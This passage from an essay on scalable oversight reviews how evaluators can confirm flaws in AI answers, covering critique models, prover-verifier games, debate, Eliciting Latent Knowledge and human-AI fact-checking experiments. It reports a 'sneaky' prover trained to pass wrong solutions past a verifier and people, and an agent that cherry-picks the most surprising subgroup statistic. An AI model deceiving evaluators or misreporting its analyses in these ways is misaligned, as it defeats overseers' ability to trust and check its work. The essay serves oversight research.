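A long enough search would find the false step in an obfuscated argument, but an answer can be flawed even if every step in it is true.

**Omissions** give a critic nothing to quote. A report that recommends a drug may never mention that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, though no sentence in it is false. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, where they had a language model check reviewers' criticisms against 101 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. To mark a criticism as refuted, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a script confirmed that the quotation was there. One reviewer was surprised that a submission didn't mention a paper by de Haan and others, and a single sentence discussing that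 paper was enough to refute the complaint. To uphold a claim that something was missing, the model had to search for it under at least three terms and find nothing. An evaluator who wants to confirm that result has to repeat the search and accept that the terms were the right ones. This is manageable for a citation, which contains a name, but a missing consideration could appear in any words.

Of the specific criticisms that could be checked against the paper itself, the model refuted 18.2% and upheld 34.1%. Some of the refuted criticisms may have been fair when written, because the model checked the final papers, and authors could have added missing material after the review.

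To catch omissions, Liu and colleagues used past reviews to write a checklist of 100 questions that a paper's text can answer, so an evaluator can look up the omissions it covers. In a small trial with 20 participants and six papers, people with a completed checklist put 22% of pairs of papers in the wrong order of merit, compared with 48% without one. A checklist can't help with an omission that nobody foresaw.

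**Poor design.** A program that copies the same tax rule into 40 places can pass every test, but if the rule changes, a programmer has to find all 40. A critic can list the copies, or make a trial change and count the edits, and the evaluator can check either one. Neither shows that the rule will change, or that updating the copies will take more work than designing the program better now. Waiting doesn't settle the question either, because the criticism compares future work on two programs, and only one of them will be built. Research plans raise the same difficulty. Buhl and colleagues worry that good judgement about what to study may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument.

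**Judgements of quality or value**, such as that a paper's techniques look incremental, are hard to turn into checkable evidence. In the peer-review study, the model upheld 13.9% of reviewers' judgements of this kind and refuted 6.8%, leaving almost four in five unsettled because no passage could settle them. Reviewers did not disagree more about these judgements than about specific criticisms. About 40% of them matched something the other committee had said about the same paper, compared with 31% of the specific criticisms. A survey can test whether most readers find a paper unclear, but the evaluator still has to decide how much that should count. Buhl and colleagues leave questions of value out of their safety case.

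**Existence without a construction.** A college has to fit 60 exams into eight time slots so that no student has two at once, and an AI system answers that a suitable timetable exists. If the answer is wrong, a critic can't refute it by showing one timetable that fails, because there are 8^60 possible timetables, more than 10^54. Sometimes a short refutation exists. For example, if every two of nine exams share a student, those nine need nine different slots. But this is the graph-colouring problem with eight colours, so there may be no short refutation.

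A check derived from a specification can't reveal a fault in the specification itself. Suppose a hospital asks for a schedule that minimises the average wait in its emergency department. Two patients arrive together, and one needs ten minutes of treatment while the other needs an hour. Treating the quick case first gives waits of 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 5. Treating the long case first gives waits of 0 and 60 minutes, an average of 30. The best schedule by this measure therefore puts long cases last, including heart attacks. Anyone reading the schedule can see that a heart attack patient waits for hours, but it still passes the check because it minimises the average wait, as the hospital asked.

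Li and colleagues give the example of a research agent that computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and reports the most surprising one. The agent should not do this, but the person who sets the task may never say so. If none of 200 subgroups has a real effect, testing each at the usual 5% level will still flag about ten of them. An evaluator who reruns only the reported analysis will get the published figure and see no sign of the other tests.

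### Making the answer carry the burden

In all these cases, the answer stands until a critic refutes it. An evaluator could instead reject any answer it can't check within its budget. The protocol for ranking models on mathematics does this when a claim of obscurity is upheld. Prover-estimator debate also works this way, because the critic wins when neither side can find a flaw.

Requiring checkable evidence solves the timetable problem, since the system must produce the timetable, which anyone can check against the list of students. It also works for primes, because every prime has a short certificate, so an honest system never needs to argue range by range. For subgroup statistics, the evaluator can require a plan written before the analysis and a log of everything the agent ran.

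Some good answers fail when an evaluator requires support it can check. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator receives 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. Critics can demonstrate flaws in 30 of the bad answers. Of the good answers, 35 come with support that the evaluator can check, and two bad answers also pass that check.

| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are good |
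|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless a critic shows a flaw | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Accept only what passes a check | 35 | 2 | 95% |

The stricter rule keeps out 18 more bad answers and loses 15 good ones. It is worth adopting if accepting a bad answer does more than 15/18 (83%) as much harm as losing a good one. Elasky and colleagues think wrong acceptances do more harm in training, which favours the strict rule there. A doctor with one patient might prefer the looser rule, since discarding a correct diagnosis can be fatal.

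The lost answers are also the ones that rest on experience or on long, fragile arguments. In these cases, Barnes and Christiano expect experts to be more confident than any argument a layperson could check would justify. Moving the burden of proof achieves little for poor design and judgements of value. No answer can come with a short proof that its design will age well, so an evaluator who demanded one would have to reject every answer.

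### Training systems to write checkable answers

Fewer good answers fail checks if the systems that write them learn to make them easy to verify. *Prover-verifier games*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train systems to do this. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues applied them to language models in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers.

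A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people who had taken no part in it and had little time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. They judged the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, but it reached higher accuracy than training for checkability.

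The prover-verifier game needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues used problems that most adults could solve with enough time. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about deep flaws, where the evaluator lacks the concepts as well as the time.

Later work has moved to harder material. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in 2025, where one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. They also discuss a 2026 result by Chen and others on how an AI system can prove that it correctly carried out a long computation that consults human judgement many times. The method works if the computation's outcome would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of those judgements, or if the judgements follow a particular algebraic pattern. Human judgements are unlikely to follow such a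 pattern, so the method probably has to rely on robustness to errors, which the debate protocols also require.

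## Can a critique teach an evaluator enough to confirm a deep flaw?

When a flaw has no witness that the evaluator can check, a critic that wants more than trust has to teach. The evaluator has learned enough if it can do three things:

1. Restate the flaw in its own words.
2. Recognise the same kind of flaw in a new case.
3. Reject a false report of that kind of flaw.

Suppose an evaluator who has never heard of integer limits reads the explanation of the binary search bug. To restate it, the evaluator would have to say that two positions can each be under the limit while their sum is over it. A new case could be a Java program that refuses to read part of a file if `offset + length > size`. With an offset of 2,000,000,000 and a length of 500,000,000, the sum wraps round to −1,794,967,296, so the program allows a request it should refuse. A false report could come from a critic that finds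 the same midpoint calculation in a Python program and calls it the same bug. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the sum cannot overflow, but an evaluator who had learned only that adding positions is dangerous would accept the report.

An evaluator's acceptance of a reported flaw is stronger evidence when the evaluator is better at rejecting false reports. If it accepts real flaws with probability h and false reports with probability a, its acceptance multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by h / a. Starting from even odds, acceptance by an evaluator that accepts 90% of real flaws and 30% of false reports raises the probability to 75%. If the evaluator accepts 95% of both, the probability stays at 50%, even if it can repeat the explanation well.

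### The chain of prerequisites

In the operator theory dispute described earlier, the critic's one-sentence objection was that the answer mistook the Hilbert–Schmidt norm for the trace norm. Both norms measure the size of a matrix. If a matrix has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. A newcomer can learn this in a minute and could then restate the flaw.

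To confirm the flaw, the newcomer also has to know which norm the theorem needs. The difference matters most for infinite matrices. An infinite diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has a Hilbert–Schmidt norm of about 1.28, but its trace norm is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. To see how this affects the answer, the newcomer has to understand what operators are, what the theorem assumes about them and where the proof uses that assumption, and each of these ideas depends on others.

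How much a critique can teach an evaluator depends more on how many ideas the evaluator lacks than on how long the critique is. A one-sentence objection can take a term of study to confirm, while a ten-page trace of a program may need only arithmetic. As a rough model, suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of grasping each missing idea, independently of the others. Its chance of grasping all the ideas in a chain is 73% for three ideas, 35% for ten, and 12% for twenty. The evaluator may also not notice which idea it has misunderstood.

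A critic could also teach something false. If it told the evaluator that Python stores positions as 32-bit integers, the evaluator could reason correctly from that claim and still accept the false report. The evaluator can guard against this by learning from a textbook or manual that the critic does not control. An evaluator who spends an hour learning about integer limits this way can also use the lesson on every program it reviews afterwards. Teaching therefore takes the least time per flaw when the flaws recur within one field, and the most when the evaluator will never need the prerequisites again.

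### What AI-written critiques achieved

In an early test of AI-written critiques at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a model on people's critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Workers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. In half of the trials, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing an honest job, and some from people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

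With the model's help, workers found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. On the model's own summaries, they found some fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of assisted workers' critiques valid and 73% of unassisted workers' critiques valid, so the help did not make workers noticeably less careful about what they accepted.

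Workers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, but they may not have needed to learn anything from those critiques. The critic had learned from the same pool of workers, and Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. The experiment is good evidence that a critic saves people from searching for flaws they can recognise, but it included few deep flaws that a critique would have had to teach them to understand.

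Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model can detect flaws that it can't put into words. The model wrote two answers to each question. They compared the answer the model thought less likely to have a flaw with the answer that people or an automatic check chose, based on how serious the model's critiques of the two answers were. If the model's own picks are better, it is using information that its critiques leave out. The model's picks were better for the summaries and a logic puzzle, while picks based on critiques were better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew.

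The puzzle result is striking because a critique only had to name one condition that the answer broke, as a witness. But a gap does not always mean that the model knows of a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could instead recognise a worker's writing style and guess that this worker tends to make mistakes. Whether or not the model knows of a specific flaw, it has nothing to teach if it cannot say what is wrong.

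In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to harder material by training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed it. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on naturally occurring bugs.

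McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' poor results: their reviews were short, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. A bug that reviewers can't see without knowing an unfamiliar library is a deep flaw for them, so this experiment probably contained some. But it cannot show whether the critiques taught the contractors enough to confirm these flaws, because the people rating critiques of buggy code were given a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues provided the description because they expected contractors to struggle to check critiques that made obscure claims, and they found that raters agreed with one another more when they had it.

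CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs contained fewer false claims but were no more complete. The contractors therefore helped mainly by rejecting false reports, which is one sign of understanding, but they missed some.

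The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", mostly on subjects other than code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who could see the critique reviewed the answer and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second reviewers had no critique. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT selecting worse answers for review and part from the help it gave reviewers, but some may come from the critiques persuading them.

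Since then, critics have moved from reviewing snippets to reviewing whole projects. Maja Trębacz worked on CriticGPT and later on the OpenAI code reviewer described earlier, whose developers count the effort of verifying each finding against it. That favours findings that need little teaching. McAleese and colleagues had left open the case of bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain.

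### Learning or deferring

An evaluator's verdicts can improve even if it learns nothing. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Confirmation Bias*. They suspected that many participants had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

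This strategy can score higher than either partner alone. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. The model gets 70% right on every kind of question. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. But on the 60% of questions the person doesn't know, which are the ones where flaws are deep, the team accepts all the model's errors.

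The transcripts fit this suspicion for the factual questions. Conversations that led to a correct answer had 4.5 human turns on average, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best with no conversation. Harder questions probably take longer to discuss, so the pattern doesn't prove that people deferred. The pattern didn't appear in a second test on long stories that participants had no time to read, where few could have known the answer themselves.

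For their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, and half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate it.

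GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the research questions were right on 73% of items and those without on 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with the model. After their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though confidence in those rose less. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, but this was weak evidence because their searches were unlikely to find a flaw. Legal, medical and language experts judged that only 39% of the research questions on wrong answers would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

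The participants looked for flaws themselves, with hints of mixed quality, and no critic told them what was wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how little people can teach themselves in 20 minutes than about how much a good critic can teach them. Recchia and colleagues claim the null result only for the simple methods they tried.

Business users had similar difficulty in Virk and Liu's (2025) *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. The study gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-English accounts of how an AI system had analysed a company's sales data. It warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They did not detect any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could lead to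 bad business decisions.

Many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu broke the explanation into numbered steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. But when they also added two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. Most participants missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is ordinary knowledge in marketing. Others made invalid criticisms, such as that the AI should have tested its model on more data than it used for training.

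The samples were small, and the participants received explanations of the answer instead of critiques. A critic who said "it tried only one price" would probably have been enough in that case, since the flaw is easy to confirm. But the results suggest that restatement is a poor test of learning. The participants could describe the AI's method and had the relevant business knowledge, yet they often failed to combine the two.

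### Judging critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, judging a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, language and civil service exams. At the first level, a person answered a question alone. At the second, someone read two people's answers and reasoning, then gave a verdict. At each further level, the person also read two verdicts from the level below. Across the four levels, accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94% on school mathematics, and from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67% on an English exam.

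Evaluators at each level read more work than those at the level before, so accuracy could rise just from pooling opinions. Wen and colleagues therefore compared people judging critiques with a majority vote of critics that took about the same total effort. Judging critiques was more accurate by 4.0 percentage points in mathematics and 2.6 in puzzles about figures, but by one point or less in the other three tests. Each test had 64 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 1.6 points.

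They then had the same people judge the work of AI models that outperformed them. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly when judging different stages of the AI's work. The last column gives the AI's own accuracy when it wrote the critiques of critiques.

| Test and model | People alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques | AI's own final accuracy |
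|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |

In three of the four settings, people did worse with critiques of critiques than with critiques. People's best lead over the AI's own final accuracy was 3.9 points, or two to three questions, so someone who always agreed with the AI would have done almost as well. The experimenters had also removed questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, and the questions it always gets wrong are the ones where an evaluator most needs to find the flaw.

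AI models gained little from critiques when they did all the judging themselves. Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time, and it did no better with critiques (55.7%) or critiques of critiques (52.3%). Gemma 2 9B improved from 42.3% to 51.1%, still only about half. When both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer in about 1% of cases, with or without critiques.

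A critique helps if it narrows a dispute to something the evaluator can already judge, and another level of critique helps if it narrows the dispute further. In the operator theory example, every level would still depend on which norm the theorem needs, so the chain of prerequisites would be no shorter.

### Chess champions as pupils

The best evidence that people can learn what only an AI system knew comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in its network's activity patterns without defining them in advance. They kept the concepts that were new compared with human play and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program.

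Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were taught with positions and solutions instead of written explanations. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after the lesson. In the final test they had to recognise an idea in a new case, which is much harder than repeating an explanation. Their improvement shows that examples can teach a concept nobody has put into words.

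The conditions were very favourable. The grandmasters already had almost every prerequisite, so the chain was about as short as possible. The selection had removed concepts that the weaker program could not learn, and the gains still varied between concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so the scores measured agreement with the teacher. The study included no false lessons, so it cannot show whether the grandmasters would have rejected one. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and a proof of concept.

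### Whether teaching can keep up

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in 2021. In it, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu argue that teaching may not keep pace with what models learn. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might replace the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens. A model trained to predict the footage might represent the theft internally, while its owners see a safe diamond. One remedy would be to have AI systems teach people until they could understand what the model had worked out. The report objects that training a model may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than human science, even science with AI assistance. The argument needs four premises:

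- Training can give a model useful knowledge that does not match human concepts.
- People, even with AI teachers, can fail to acquire some of that knowledge at a practical cost.
- Some flaws can be confirmed only with the knowledge that people fail to acquire.
- Developers will use the more capable model instead of waiting for people to catch up.

The chess study supports the premise that training produces knowledge outside human concepts, at least in a game with unlimited practice and a clear result. Saunders and colleagues cite the report when they warn that a model may be unable to say what is wrong with an answer. The gap they measured is consistent with that warning, but it does not show that the missing knowledge was outside human concepts.

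The chess result is the strongest counterexample to the argument that people can't catch up, because the pupils learned some of the unfamiliar concepts. But the concepts were selected for teachability, so the result can't show what share of such concepts people can learn. Recchia and colleagues found that 20 minutes of research was not enough for lay people on questions that human specialists could answer, although a good tutor might have helped more. Neither study compared how quickly people and models learn.

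The premise that some flaws need this knowledge is the hardest to support. An evaluator doesn't have to learn everything the model knows to confirm one flaw. The vault's owners know what a stolen diamond is, and if a critic told them about the picture, they could open the door and look. The argument applies only where every practical check has been compromised or none exists, as with some of the flaws that resist checkable evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any case in which a method would fail, so one such case is enough for them. An evaluator choosing how to spend its time would need to know how common these cases are, and neither the report nor the experiments on critics give a figure.

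Whether developers would wait for evaluators to learn depends as much on the cost of teaching them as on what people can learn. Developers might afford to teach a few specialists for a medical system or critical software, where one wrong acceptance could do serious harm, but seldom for everyday labelling.

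## Do people judge better with explanations or with evidence?

Teaching takes time, which is a reason to find out how well evaluators do with evidence instead. Researchers have compared explanations with evidence mainly in experiments where an AI system gives a verdict, such as "this sentence is inaccurate", and a person makes the final decision. The verdict can be that an answer is right or that it is wrong, so the results show how well people decide with AI help in general, not only how well they confirm flaws.

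### Explanations people can verify

Fok and Weld proposed that explanations help only by letting people verify the AI's answer. Their theory was meant to make sense of confusing earlier results. Many studies had found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more, whether or not it was right. Few had found *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

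In their maze example, a person who can trace the path that the AI system draws needs to solve the maze only when that path goes through a wall. This kind of help is useful even from a poor system. Suppose a system that labels pictures is right 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether the label is right. Someone who labels 80% of the pictures correctly alone would then get

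0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the system says the north exit is the nearest and draws a path to it. The path shows that people can reach the north exit, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the system drew the shortest path to all three exits. Even then, people could only compare the lengths of the three paths. They would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit, which is a claim about every possible path.

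Most explanations in this research describe how the system reached its answer. A system that judges whether a film review is positive may highlight the phrases that influenced it most. If it calls a review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the review ends in disappointment, the highlights look reasonable even though the verdict is wrong. Highlighting works better for a factual question with a trusted source, where a reader can confirm from one highlighted sentence that Einstein was born in Ulm.

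Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, by their classification, the explanation did not let people verify the system's answer, and people working with the system did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people and system together did better than either alone. In the other three, they also did better together although the explanation did not allow verification, but people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and confidence.

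No result in the table contradicts the theory, but this is weaker support than it seems. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. They also had to answer yes or no, although they describe verification as a matter of degree. The tasks differ in other ways too. In several of the 21 failures, people had to predict things like whether a defendant would commit another crime, which nobody can know for certain in advance. One of the five successes is Bowman's chatbot experiment, which Recchia and colleagues suspect rewarded deference.

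### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

A fairer test keeps the task and the AI system the same and changes only what people see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran one at Google DeepMind, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and could search the web. To help them, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program discarded any output with a quotation that did not match its source word for word.

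The researchers ran this system 50 times on each sentence. They took the majority verdict as its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with it as its confidence. The correct label for each sentence was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The system labeled 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

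Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows three of the groups' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

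| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | System's verdict right | System's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not give the last figure as a number, but it can be calculated from the others as (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395, or about 45. A caption gives accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the figures for right and wrong verdicts.

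Quotations helped raters when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict helped more when the system was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than they would have with no help. Adding the system's confidence didn't solve the problem. Raters who saw the verdict and the confidence without any reasoning also did significantly worse on sentences the system got wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without a verdict, did somewhat worse on these sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

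The harm is better established than the benefit. Quotations were the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95^9 = 37%.

Quotations were also not significantly better than most other kinds of help. By contrast, the harm from a wrong verdict with reasoning was significant (p < 0.001), and it appeared again in a repeat of the experiment where raters could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

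The group that saw two opposing outputs had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though this was not significantly lower than the accuracy of the group with no help. These raters did not follow the system when it was wrong, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them stopped paying attention.

Quotations may mislead raters less than explanations because they can be accurate even when the verdict is wrong. In a sample output from the paper, the system checks the claim that strawberries provide a significant portion of the recommended daily vitamin C. In its reasoning, it cites a daily need of 40 mg and a database entry of 58.8 mg per 100 grams, and it concludes that the claim is accurate. But one of the sources it quotes puts the usual content between 5 and 50 mg. At 5 mg, 100 grams would supply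 only an eighth of the daily need. A rater who reads only the reasoning wouldn't see this range.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Their accuracy on the difficult sentences was now 74.1% without help, and quotations no longer improved it significantly. The full output, which included a verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that help which works for beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve. This is plausible because practised raters are probably better at finding good sources themselves, but luck may instead have exaggerated the earlier gain.

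Jain and colleagues also tested letting the system decide when its confidence was high and having people decide the rest by majority vote. This gave 89.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people had quotations, but that round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the gain may come from practice. In the later round, the same arrangement reached 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. The researchers also chose the 62% confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

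### When agreeing with the AI looks like good judgement

An older experiment found a similar pattern with a weaker model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, divided 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half of them were true. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations after reading ten passages from Wikipedia, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

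| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People with explanations got 74% right and people with passages got 73%. Those with explanations were also much faster, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half. An evaluator who chose explanations based on these averages alone would miss that people with explanations did worse on the model's mistakes than people who had only the claim.

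Adding the passages to the explanation did not fix this. People who had both took as long as people who had only the passages, so they probably read the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they still got only 43% right, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. Evaluators may not use the evidence they are given. Elasky and colleagues also saw this when a model judge dismissed a correct failing input.

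People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, the model called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, which is true, and then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. The evaluator can check a contradiction like this without knowing anything about Hughes. More capable models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would make their wrong explanations harder to reject.

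How often the AI is right largely determines which kind of help looks better. Let c be the probability that the AI is right. People judge correctly with probability r when it is right and w when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is

c × r + (1 − c) × w.

With the figures from Si and colleagues, explanations give higher accuracy than passages if

87c + 35(1 − c) > 79c + 54(1 − c),

which means that c must be above 19/27, or about 70%. With the figures from Jain and colleagues, reasoning and a verdict beat quotations alone only if c is above about 74%. GPT-3.5 was right more often than the first threshold requires, and the Gemini system was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences. This is enough to explain why explanations came out slightly ahead in one experiment and behind in the other.

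But someone who always agrees with the AI has an accuracy of c. This beats reading explanations when c is above 35/48, or 73%, with the older figures, and above 76% with the newer ones. So explanations beat both evidence and automatic agreement only if the AI's accuracy falls in a range about two or three percentage points wide. The calculation assumes that r and w stay the same as c changes, which may not be true, and the figures come from small groups. Still, it suggests that much of what explanations add to average accuracy comes from agreement with a system that is usually right, which is little use to an evaluator who needs to catch its mistakes.

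### An experiment where explanations did no measurable harm

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a more favourable result when they showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty, and four of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. One group got no other help, another got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. Both kinds of explanation quoted the documents. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

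People who read an explanation of the verdict accepted 109 of 276 wrong verdicts (39.5%). People with no explanation accepted 98 of 276 (35.5%), and people who read about the system's uncertainty accepted 90 of 280 (32.1%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study had only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one. Explanations did affect how much people read. Without them, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

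Warren and colleagues think that access to evidence, and explanations that focus on it, may have protected people from wrong verdicts. Access can't be the only reason, because people in both of the other experiments did badly when they had evidence and a wrong explanation together. Differences in the set-up probably also matter:

- **The comparison group.** People without an explanation still saw the verdict and the system's certainty. In the Google DeepMind experiment, that combination was enough to mislead raters. If it had already misled some people in every group, an explanation would have had less room to do further harm.
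- **The choice people made.** Someone who chose more research could avoid a wrong verdict without knowing what was wrong with it. The other two experiments asked people to decide whether the claim or sentence was accurate.
- **The amount of reading.** Two documents beside the claim take less effort than ten passages averaging 188 words each.

In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether the claims were true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers asked instead whether people would use its verdict. How much an evaluator relies on evidence may therefore depend on what it is asked. The result is encouraging for systems that put sources next to the verdict, but people still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show that explanations are harmless.

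### Tests and running programs

Evidence about a program can be stronger than a quotation, because the evaluator can run the program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 programmers three small tasks, each with five candidate programs of which only one was correct. The programmers had to find the correct one, and they could run the code. They did each task with a different kind of help:

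| Help | Tasks solved correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The five programs only | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Say whether each of two proposed tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the expected result for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

In the last two set-ups, the tool removed any program that disagreed with the programmer's answers. Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Programmers reported less mental effort with either form of test, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

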